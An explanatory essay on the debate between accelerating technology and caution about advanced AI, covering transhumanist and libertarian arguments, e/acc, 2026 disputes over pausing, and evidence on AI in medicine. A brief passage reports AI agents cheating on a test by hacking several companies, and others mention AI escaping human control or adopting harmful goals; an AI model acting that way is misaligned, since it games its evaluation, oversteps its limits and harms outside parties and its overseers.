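# Philosophical arguments for accelerating technology and the case for caution about advanced AI

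## What the dispute is about

Accelerationists hold that technology should advance as fast as possible, whether by deliberately speeding up its development or by removing what slows it. Some want to escape ageing and death. Others argue from individual liberty and free markets, or from the benefits of economic growth, and a few appeal to evolution and the physics of the universe. In the 2020s the debate has been mostly about artificial intelligence, because many researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, think AI could end in disaster and want to slow or regulate it.

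Many people who are cautious about advanced AI also want longer lives, open markets and growth, so asking who is for or against progress does not help much. There are also more than two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

Much of the case for speed comes from two older philosophies, transhumanism and libertarianism. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and death. Libertarianism is the political view that individual liberty and property come first and that coercion, above all by the state, needs special justification. Neither is a view about AI, and a person can hold one without the other. For example, a transhumanist may reject libertarianism and favour a huge state research programme.

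The case for caution has its own terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith 2026) gives a small example, in which a swarm of AI agents tried to cheat on a test by hacking several companies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, so it could include a future in which people survive but are powerless and dependent on machines.

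### How the argument reached the public

The Extropians of the late 1980s and 1990s were an early organised group of this kind. They gathered around the magazine *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in 1988. They hoped for vastly longer lives and strongly disliked state control.

The word "accelerationism" has a separate, academic origin. In the 1990s Nick Land and others around the University of Warwick wrote about capitalism as a force that intensifies itself until machines surpass humanity. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name in 2010, and some left-wing writers then took up the idea in the hope of getting beyond capitalism. Human welfare in the ordinary sense played little part in Land's version. (Far-right groups that want to hasten social collapse use the same word for something else again.)

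A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The movement's founders attach a thermodynamic theory of life to it, but according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, e/acc was at first clearer about its adversaries than its aims. Its main adversaries were AI safety, the field that studies the dangers of AI, and effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good. Jezos and a second founder, Bayeslord, have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, but they object to fear as the main guide to innovation.

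Advocates of caution organised too. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the start, many of them technologists. The New Atlantis calls the technologists' support odd, since inventors have usually promoted their inventions and left others to worry about them.

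The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though not fake. He argues that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.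 He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

That figure is one man's estimate. The resignation brought such fears to a different audience but added little evidence for them, and Smith points out that little in the episode was new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google over similar fears in 2023, and in an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median respondent had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10 percent.

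Politicians and company heads responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause is a temporary, deliberate halt to developing or deploying the most capable systems. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the worry about commercial racing but asked why the industry should police itself, given that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

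Amodei did not propose a pause, and in a second essay, of 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied the next day that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international agreement. If China will not agree, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

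### What "faster" can mean

All these people want to change the speed of something, but often of different things.

General enthusiasm for progress covers vaccines, reactors, rockets and AI, while the proposals of autumn 2026 concern only AI, and mainly its most capable systems. A person can consistently want faster progress in every field except AI. To argue that AI should advance faster because technology in general should, one must also claim either that AI resembles other technologies in the respects that matter or that they depend on it, for instance because AI will find cures for diseases.

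Research and deployment can also move at different speeds. Amodei wants to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Hospitals and firms could meanwhile adopt existing models as quickly as they liked. A rule that requires approval before release, by contrast, delays use while laboratories keep developing models. Someone who mainly hopes for cheap medical advice next year and mainly fears a superintelligence in 2030 has reason to prefer slow research and quick deployment, and neither "accelerationist" nor "decelerationist" describes that person well.

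The dispute is also about whether haste changes the result. If a technology will turn out the same whenever it comes, bringing it forward by five years is worth five years of its benefits. But haste may also change what people build, who builds it first, or how well they understand it, and in that case the choice is between different futures. Lifland's case depends on such an effect, because he thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slowdown. So does Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, since it matters to him who arrives first. A slower pace now also need not mean a later arrival. Rao (2026) takes "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" as his motto in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

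A government can accelerate technology by repealing a rule or by paying for research. A libertarian has reason to support the repeal but oppose the tax that funds the research, while someone who cares only about growth may want both. Arguments against regulation therefore don't justify subsidising data centres.

### The form of the argument

Arguments for acceleration differ in what they prize, but they need the same three premises:

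- a value premise: longer life, or liberty, or wealth, is good;
- a causal premise: faster technology brings more of it;
- a comparative premise: the gain exceeds the added risk, and no other policy would do better.

Most accelerationist writing focuses on the value premise, which few people deny. The argument depends mostly on the comparative premise, as an example from medicine shows.

A hypothetical new heart drug has one large trial left, which will take two years. If the drug is safe, it will save 10,000 lives a year, so skipping the trial saves 20,000. If it has a hidden toxicity that the trial would reveal, skipping the trial saves nobody and kills 100,000 patients before doctors trace the cause. A middle course is to give the drug at once to the sickest tenth of patients and make the rest wait. In this example, that tenth accounts for half of the lives at stake in those two years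 and, if the drug is toxic, a tenth of the deaths. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, compared with waiting for the trial.

| Chance that the drug is toxic | Release to everyone now | Release to the sickest tenth now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14,000 | +9,000 |
| 15% | +2,000 | +7,000 |
| 30% | −16,000 | +4,000 |

Everyone in this dispute wants fewer deaths from heart disease and agrees that skipping the trial gets the drug to patients sooner. They can still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how likely the drug is to be toxic. Releasing it to everyone is better than waiting only if the chance of toxicity is below one in six. People tend to overlook the middle row, and anyone who compares only full release with waiting will miss it. At 15 percent, full release saves more lives than waiting, but it is still the wrong choice because the narrower release saves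 5,000 more lives than full release.

Because the possible losses from AI include extinction, estimating them requires deciding whose lives to count. For a drug, counting deaths is usually enough. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, the loss from extinction next year is roughly the remaining lives of the eight billion people now alive, many of whom would have died of age or disease in the coming decades unless technology saved them. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes everyone who would have been born afterwards, perhaps for millions of years, and the loss from a ten-year delay seems tiny by comparison. People who hold different views can therefore disagree about delaying AI even if they agree on every probability.

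Arguments from liberty fit the form less well. Someone who regards the freedom to invent as a right will not weigh it against expected lives in this way. For that person, the comparative premise becomes a claim about what justifies coercion and whether the risk to others is large enough to justify it.

### Facts or values?

If nearly everyone accepts the value premise, the disagreement must be about a later step in the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for it in public remarks. They used three large language models to break down what guests said about AI in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and writers. Two models independently divided each guest's remarks into premises, and the third reconciled their answers. Each premise was classified as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition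 or a moral judgment. Where a guest had left a step unstated, the models supplied it, on the assumption that the guest was trying to be coherent.

The procedure yielded 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. Truong and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and found a real conflict in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They had the models identify the root of each conflict, meaning the point of disagreement that did not depend on an earlier one. The root was a claim about cause and effect in about 37 percent of the pairs, a forecast in 27 percent, a present fact in 19 percent and a definition in 17 percent. It was a moral judgment in about 1 percent, though moral judgments made up 15 percent of the premises.

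Throughout the causal disputes, optimists tended to see AI as something that people design and can therefore correct, while pessimists tended to see it as something that emerges from training with properties nobody planned. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, believes that designers can control how AI behaves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, believes that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. He also thinks a pause is necessary but a global one is not feasible, so believing in the danger does not necessarily lead to a workable policy.

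The same method found no moral roots in 39 disagreements about AI and jobs, where causal claims were the root in 59 percent. The tiny moral share should still be interpreted with some care. The 1,072 pairs come from only 69 conclusions, and a premise that one guest favors can turn up in dozens of pairs. More than 90 percent of the moral premises were unspoken, so the language models wrote them, typically in a form that nobody would dispute, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad.

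Truong and colleagues also examined a different question from that of acceleration. Their pairs concern whether AI endangers humanity. Two guests who agreed about the size of that danger could still disagree about how many years of delay would be worth accepting to halve it, whose lives should count, and whether a government may force anyone to wait.

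## The transhumanist case: ageing, death and the cost of waiting

People who expect technology to end ageing can measure the harm of delay by counting the people who die in the meantime. This is probably the most powerful argument for speed, since it appeals to the lives of people who already exist. Its moral premises are fairly easy to accept, at least in a mild form, but the medical forecast that connects them to AI is much harder to judge.

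### What is wrong with ageing

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More rejects the charge that transhumanists are terrified of death. He thinks being dead is nothing at all, and that death is bad because it ends a person's chances to experience, create and improve. Philosophers call this the deprivation account. People usually grieve less for someone who dies at 90 than for someone who dies at 20, because the older person had little left to lose. But if medicine could give a 90-year-old another healthy century, dying at 90 would deprive them of a great deal.

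More also denies that biology has any moral authority or that human nature has any "claim on our allegiance". In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009), a humorous open letter he read out at a conference in 1999, he thanks nature for language and foresight, complains that people age and die just as they start to become wise, and announces seven amendments to the human constitution. The first begins, "We will no longer tolerate the tyranny of aging and death." Natural selection favours bodies that reproduce, and keeping them in repair for 150 years would have done little to help them reproduce, so the present human lifespan is no guide to how long people ought to live.

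Altering the body can be risky even if its natural state has no moral authority. *Wisdom of Nature*, a paper on human enhancement, recommends asking why evolution has not already made a proposed improvement. Sometimes there is a reassuring answer, as with lifespan, and sometimes the lack of one suggests a hidden drawback. The paper also points out that both sides rely on beliefs they seldom state. Many opponents of enhancement intuitively feel that nature is wise, and transhumanist judgments seem more plausible to people who assume it generally isn't.

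The remaining moral premise is morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body and mind. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from the more familiar rights to live and to seek happiness. Because people differ in what makes them happy, they need the freedom to seek happiness in their own ways. That freedom means little without control of one's own body, since anyone who can coerce a person's body can dictate what that person does. For some people, pursuing happiness requires changing the body, whether through hair dye, surgery or some future treatment that alters the brain. Sandberg confines the argument to informed, consenting adults. The right also protects refusal, so a state may not force a cure on a disabled person who does not want one.

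Sandberg's right is a negative one: it forbids interference but obliges nobody to help. A government would violate it by banning an anti-ageing drug, but not by declining to fund ageing research. Sandberg also argues that such choices should be left to individuals because their mistakes mostly affect themselves, while a central authority's mistakes affect everyone. This is a good reason to let people take an experimental drug, but not to let a company build a superintelligence, because a mistake there could also affect everyone.

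Nick Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values", first published in 2003, explains why someone might want more than a longer life. A chimpanzee cannot grasp what it is like to be human, and there may be thoughts and experiences as far beyond us. Bostrom's core value is the opportunity to explore them, which would take more than 80 years and probably a better brain. He thinks everyone should have it, so he lists wide access among the conditions for the transhumanist project, along with technological progress and global security.

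These premises don't establish how fast anyone should go. According to More, transhumanism "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules". The case for haste needs a further argument, and Bostrom supplied one in the style of a children's story.

### The dragon and the king

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002; published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005) describes a mountain-sized dragon that demands a daily tribute of old people. The tribute has risen from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Every attempt to kill the dragon has failed, so people have adapted. The king builds a railway to carry the victims, clerks keep the lists, and learned men explain that being eaten is part of human dignity. When researchers discover a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, their petition for money gets lost while the king is away fighting a tiger. A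 public hearing finally wins people over, largely because a small boy says he wants his granny back. They take twelve years to build a missile, and it kills the dragon. The king's first reaction is to ask why they started so late, since they could have done it five or ten years sooner and saved millions of people.

Bostrom states the argument as follows:

1. The people in the story have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon.
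2. Our situation with ageing is the same as theirs in every respect that matters morally.
3. So we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing.

He is arguing for more years of health, and agrees that extra years of sickness would be pointless.

Most of the story defends the second step, by showing how people can stop noticing a daily catastrophe once they think nothing can be done about it. A critic can reply that the dragon is an outside attacker whose death leaves everything else as it was, whereas a cure for ageing would change careers, inheritance, family size and how long dictators last. Bostrom grants that a society without ageing would need a lot of reorganising, and that people might need to have fewer children and have them later. These are real problems, but it is hard to imagine anyone in the story wanting the dragon back to avoid them.

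The argument for urgency is based on the number of people who would die during a delay. Suppose a cure for ageing will arrive at the start of 2050. If it comes a year later instead, everyone who dies of ageing during 2050 misses it, and nobody gains anything in return. In practice a cure would reach people gradually, but this makes no difference if the delay pushes back the whole roll-out by a year. Bostrom estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, which comes to roughly 100,000 a day or 37 million a year, more than the population of Canada when he was writing. Each person who died during the delay would lose far more life than the few months that a typical new cancer drug adds.

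Near the end of the story, however, the same king chooses to wait. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people. If the missile misses, the project loses about four years, which at 100,000 deaths a day means 146 million deaths. The king sends her back to check everything again. On these numbers, he is right if the extra week lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom's fable is therefore an argument against starting research late, and it is compatible with delaying a launch that might go wrong.

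### From ageing to AI

Bostrom wanted a large public research programme on ageing, and his fable does not mention AI. The argument extends to AI if one expects AI to do that research. About 170,000 people now die every day, roughly two-thirds of them from conditions tied to ageing, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. If human scientists need a century to deal with these conditions and a superintelligence needs a decade, superintelligence is the best hope for most people who are already middle-aged. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives this as the reason a person-affecting view favours speed.

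In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses that AI could speed up medicine by compressing the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who used to work in biology, expects such a system to design experiments and direct robots or human staff to carry them out, as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

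Amodei's estimate depends on his view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The gene-editing method CRISPR is one such tool. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years or so to realise they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to Amodei that talent is scarce and that much more of it would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

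If this is right, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, reduce cancer by 95 percent, prevent Alzheimer's and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei defends the lifespan figure by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, and that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. The comparison with life expectancy is weak, as Amodei partly concedes, because most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and did little to slow ageing in adults.

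Measured results are much smaller than this. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had covered more than 200 million proteins by 2022, and its creators later won a Nobel Prize. This greatly helps research, but knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a treatment. In a Swedish screening trial of over 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 29 percent more breast cancers with 44 percent less reading work. The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, showed 1.55 cancers per thousand women diagnosed between screenings with AI, against 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

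Drugs are a closer test of Amodei's forecast. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, the 18 patients on the most effective dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) reviewed the trial results of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. Between 80 and 90 percent passed the first phase, which mainly checks safety, well above the usual rate. Only about 40 percent passed the second phase, which checks whether a drug works, roughly the same rate as for other drugs.

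Early AI tools seem to have helped chemists make molecules with better drug-like properties, but not to have made them much better at predicting which ones would treat disease. This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which concerns a far more capable system than those used to develop these drugs. But none of this work measured ageing, and a twelve-week improvement in one lung disease is very far from a lifespan of 150 years.

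### Would superintelligence deliver the cure?

Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle. Cells take time to grow, and showing directly that a drug makes people live longer takes decades. Amodei replies that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. Statistical theory supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug ten times as effective needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. For ageing, he hopes for reliable biomarkers, which are measurements that would show within months whether a treatment is slowing the process.

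This reply works better for benefits than for harms. If 300 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred, which would mean ten million people harmed if a billion healthy people took it. A trial must also run for twenty years to detect harms that take that long to appear, however well the drug works. A biomarker can also mislead, because a drug may improve the measurement without slowing ageing.

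These bottlenecks do little to reduce the harm from delaying AI. If trials take ten years after AI arrives, moving its arrival from 2030 to 2031 moves the cure from 2040 to 2041 and adds a full year of deaths. Delay does less harm only if people use the time to shorten the later stages, for example by validating biomarkers or reforming the rules for trials.

A better objection is that much of the benefit may come from narrower AI. AlphaFold cannot make plans or pursue aims of its own, and a laboratory can use it before anyone has worked out how to control a superintelligence. We should then compare superintelligence with human scientists who have very good tools, and what we lose by waiting is the difference between them. *Superintelligence 27* makes a related point about the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive. Once specific technologies offer even a modest chance of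 greatly extended life, those who hold this view should become much more afraid of catastrophe, because people now alive would have much more to lose.

Amodei would say that narrow tools mostly analyse data, while the great speed-up comes from an AI that does everything a biologist does. He may well be right, but some of his own evidence also supports a cheaper remedy. He notes that promising discoveries have often waited years because the scientific community failed to support them, and funders who took more risks could fix some of that without superintelligence.

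*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, raises a more general doubt about the benefits. Bats and chimpanzees are each clever in ways that suit their own lives, so intelligence has many dimensions, and it isn't obvious that more of it would help with a given problem. A machine with the maximum of every kind of intelligence might solve any solvable problem, but according to the paper nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited machine is more likely to be built but may lack the ability that the problem requires. The paper concludes that the benefits are too speculative to justify substantial risks.

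The paper's main example is climate change, where the difficulty is largely getting many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. Ageing is a more favourable case for AI, since a drug can work in one patient without any global agreement, and effective medicines generally get used. The paper's evidence about the limits of AI also dates from 2024 or earlier, and current systems are far more capable. It is harder to answer the paper's point that a system able to find solutions no human could find needs considerable freedom to set its own goals, and could use that freedom to adopt goals that are bad for people. Amodei's forecast depends on a system of this kind, an independent virtual scientist.

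### Does a good life need an end?

Some critics would decline a cure for ageing even if it were perfectly safe. Leon Kass, who later chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued in 2001 that people live seriously because their days are numbered. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearably dull. His example was a woman in a Czech play who has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Ross (2020), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, suggests that death, ignorance and suffering may define the human condition, and asks who would benefit from removing them. If the resulting being has none of the features that made someone human, it is unclear why that person should count its long life as a gain.

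Bostrom mocks the first of these views. The king's adviser on morality calls finitude a blessing in phrases that Bostrom took mostly verbatim from modern writers, and his note cites Kass. Mockery is a weak argument, but there are better replies. Life expectancy has nearly doubled in little more than a century, and few people think their lives mean less than their great-grandparents' did. Williams objects to living for ever, which is very different from living to 150, and More's first amendment would let each person decide how long to live. Ross's question about identity is a serious objection to copying minds into computers but a much weaker one to medical repair, because a 70-year-old with the arteries of a 30-year-old is obviously still the same person.

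Under morphological freedom, someone who believes that mortality gives life its meaning can refuse treatment, but needs a further argument to justify keeping it from everyone else. Kass's side can point to effects on society as a whole, such as an old generation that never makes room for the young. Those effects might justify term limits or new inheritance laws, but they seem a rather weak reason to let a hundred thousand people a day die.

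### The missing premise

Even if the transhumanist is right about the value of a long life and Amodei is right about biology, the case for hurrying AI still depends on the technology arriving safely, and the value of a long life is no evidence that it will. Amodei says explicitly that he is describing a world in which "everything goes right", and he calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and that world. In January 2026 he published a long essay on those risks. Fortune (2026) noted how often he cites the "constitution" that Anthropic has written for its model Claude as a safeguard, including against the model escaping human control.

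Bostrom made the same condition part of transhumanism. "Transhumanist Values" puts global security before progress and access, because extinction would end the project for good. If the king's missile had failed, the result would have been terrible, but the survivors could have built another in four years. If a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again, and the people hoping to live to 150 would lose more than anyone. For this reason some transhumanists want AI slowed. In 2026 Bostrom published a model that weighs the deaths from waiting against the risk of launching too soon. The result depends on the chance that a superintelligence built soon would be safe, and on how much a delay would improve that chance.

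## The libertarian case: freedom to invent, markets and distrust of regulators

In Bostrom's fable, the king decides when to launch the missile while his subjects wait. A libertarian would ask what gives him the right to decide. Libertarian arguments for leaving AI developers alone do not depend on AI curing ageing. One of them starts from the claim that nobody can forecast what a new technology will do.

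Writers often fail to distinguish three arguments: that people have a right to invent, that nobody knows enough to choose which inventions to allow, and that governments regulate badly even when they have good reason to regulate. Different evidence counts against each. For example, people could still have a right to invent even if most inventions turned out badly, but the argument about bad regulation would no longer apply if regulators became competent.

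### The right to compute

Libertarians in the tradition of John Locke and Robert Nozick hold that people own themselves and their labour, and come to own other things by making them or through voluntary exchange. On this view, someone who has bought a computer and the electricity to run it needs no one's permission to train an AI model on it. They don't have to show that the model will be useful, because the burden of justification is on whoever wants to stop them. People who may do this alone may also pool their property by contract, so the right extends to a company with a data centre. Sandberg's argument for morphological freedom has much the same structure, but applies to a person's body instead of their computer.

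In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to write a version of this argument into law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to own and use "computational resources", including hardware, software and algorithms, from the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. The government may restrict their lawful use only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". An interest counts as compelling only if it is of the highest order and no less restrictive measure would serve it. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for such laws and praises Montana for creating "a clear default of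 freedom".

The Act is milder than its name suggests. It binds only state and local government, and Congress can override it. Its list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and abating nuisances from data centres. It also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to write a reasonable risk management policy, though they need not do so until after they deploy the system. The bill's original title called for shutdown capabilities in such infrastructure, but legislators replaced this with the policy requirement.

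This moral argument establishes a right, and a critic can rebut it by showing that a particular use of property violates other people's rights. Free-market writers accept this in ordinary cases. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, objected to people who thought the freedom to innovate let them ignore other people's contracts. Nobody thinks that owning a furnace entitles the owner to poison the neighbours, but it is much harder to say when merely exposing them to a risk violates their rights, a problem that troubled Nozick himself.

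Montana's test does not settle that problem. Preventing human extinction is surely a compelling interest, so a court or legislator applying the test would have to ask whether a restriction was necessary and whether a narrower one would be enough. Answering those questions requires evidence about AI, which a theory of property cannot supply.

### What nobody can know in advance

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1974, made a different case for liberty. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning. If a planner knew everyone's preferences and all the available resources, finding the best use of those resources would be a problem of pure logic, but no single mind ever has that information. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as that of a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise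 sail half-empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in place and quality.

So decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who must still take account of events elsewhere. Prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, or if someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and tin users everywhere economise. Makers of substitutes adjust too, and hardly any of these people need to know what happened.

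This is a strong argument against planning an economy, but it applies less directly to safety rules. Hayek grants that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though he adds that someone must first choose them. Whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, is a scientific question that the man on the spot may be unable to answer.

Hayek's argument about new technology comes from *The Constitution of Liberty*, and FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960) reprints the relevant text. In it, he moves from facts scattered among many people to facts that nobody has discovered yet. He argues that progress depends on lucky combinations of skill and circumstance. Nobody can predict who will hit on them, so the only way to guarantee that person freedom is to give it to everyone. This must include the freedom to do things that look pointless or undesirable, since a society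 that permits only what it already knows to be beneficial will never find out what else is beneficial. Hayek infers that a freedom used by one person in a million may benefit the majority more than a freedom that everyone uses.

He acknowledges that the risks include "serious failure or relapse even for the majority", and that people get only a high probability of a net gain in return. That is a good bet if a society can make it repeatedly and learn from the failures, but a much worse one if a single failure can prevent any further attempts. If a society ran one bold experiment a year, each with a 1 percent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a century would be about 37 percent, however well the experiments it survived turned out.

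### From ignorance to a default rule

Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) applied Hayek's thinking to technology and culture. It contrasts dynamists, who welcome open-ended trial and error, with reactionaries, who want to ban change, and technocrats, who want to control where it leads. Dynamists still need rules. *The Bonds of Life*, a version of part of the book published in *Reason* magazine, argues that these rules should be simple and general, let people act on their own knowledge and make binding commitments, and protect criticism and competition. People can create stricter rules of their own within that framework.

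The fishers of Alanya in Turkey started making their own rules in the 1970s, when overfishing was causing violent disputes. Their cooperative experimented for more than a decade before settling on a rota that gives every boat two turns a year at each site. The fishers enforce it themselves, because anyone who takes a good spot out of turn meets the crew whose turn it is. Officials in the capital could hardly have designed the rota, since they did not know the fishing grounds. Unlike AI companies, the fishers would also suffer most of the harm if their rules failed, so they had a strong incentive to get them right.

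Postrel gives the example of Habitat, an online world of the 1980s whose programmers could change any rule at will. Players found a machine that sold dolls for 75 tokens and another, in a different region, that bought them for 100. They traded dolls between the two until they could afford crystal balls, did the same with those, and quintupled the money supply overnight. Postrel uses the story to argue that rule makers cannot foresee what clever people will do. But the engineers also lost control of a system they had built, and people worry that the same could happen with advanced AI.

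In *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer 2016), Adam Thierer argues that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems if they develop. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he describes as requiring innovators to prove that an invention will cause no harm. Many defenders of precaution claim only that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Thierer thinks policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes. When harms appear, he generally prefers education, social pressure, voluntary standards and the enforcement of existing law to new rules that require permission in advance.

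Thierer calls this a default and says it is not absolute. In his book, he argues that precaution may be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as justified examples.

Human extinction would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. People dispute whether it is highly probable or immediate, and the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gave in the survey mentioned earlier would not ordinarily count as highly probable. If a harm must meet all five conditions, Thierer's rule probably forbids restricting AI on these grounds. But then it is also hard to justify restricting uranium, since most people who wanted some would not build a bomb. It makes more sense to weigh the conditions together, so that a severe enough harm can justify precaution at a lower probability. On that reading, someone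 can accept permissionless innovation for almost everything and still want controls on the few most capable AI systems.

The argument from ignorance therefore establishes a presumption in favour of allowing new technology. Evidence of a danger that trial and error could not correct would rebut that presumption. It is also weaker where there are few independent experiments, as with advanced AI, where only a handful of companies train the most capable models, often by similar methods. Hayek objected chiefly to any organisation having exclusive power to stop others from trying. A company whose superintelligence could shut down every competitor would have that power, so a follower of Hayek has reason to fear such a company as well as the state.

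### Who benefits from regulation?

Even if the presumption fails and some restriction would be justified in principle, a libertarian can doubt that the government will impose the right one. The classic source for this doubt is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that industries usually acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

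Stigler argues that an industry with political influence prefers rules to cash because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash, whereas rules can keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Federal control of deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 percent. Industries get the rules they want because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. ProMarket (2021) traces this mechanism to the economist Mancur Olson.

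Stigler's main test concerned lorries, which were taking business from the railways in the 1920s and 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries and where railways specialised in long hauls, which lorries could not yet match. Limits were also looser where the roads were better. Stigler treats road quality as a measure of the public's interest in protecting its highways, so by his own measure the public interest seems to have had some influence too.

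Another ProMarket article, written for the paper's fiftieth anniversary, praises Stigler's insight but argues that he overclaimed. Two brief case studies are thin support for a general law of regulation, and the theory does not easily explain why, within about a decade of the paper, the United States abolished much of the regulation that protected airlines and hauliers from competition. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends the more moderate view that even rules that improve safety overall can reduce competition, because large firms can afford the lawyers and paperwork more easily than small ones. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened American financial rules, many smaller banks left the market.

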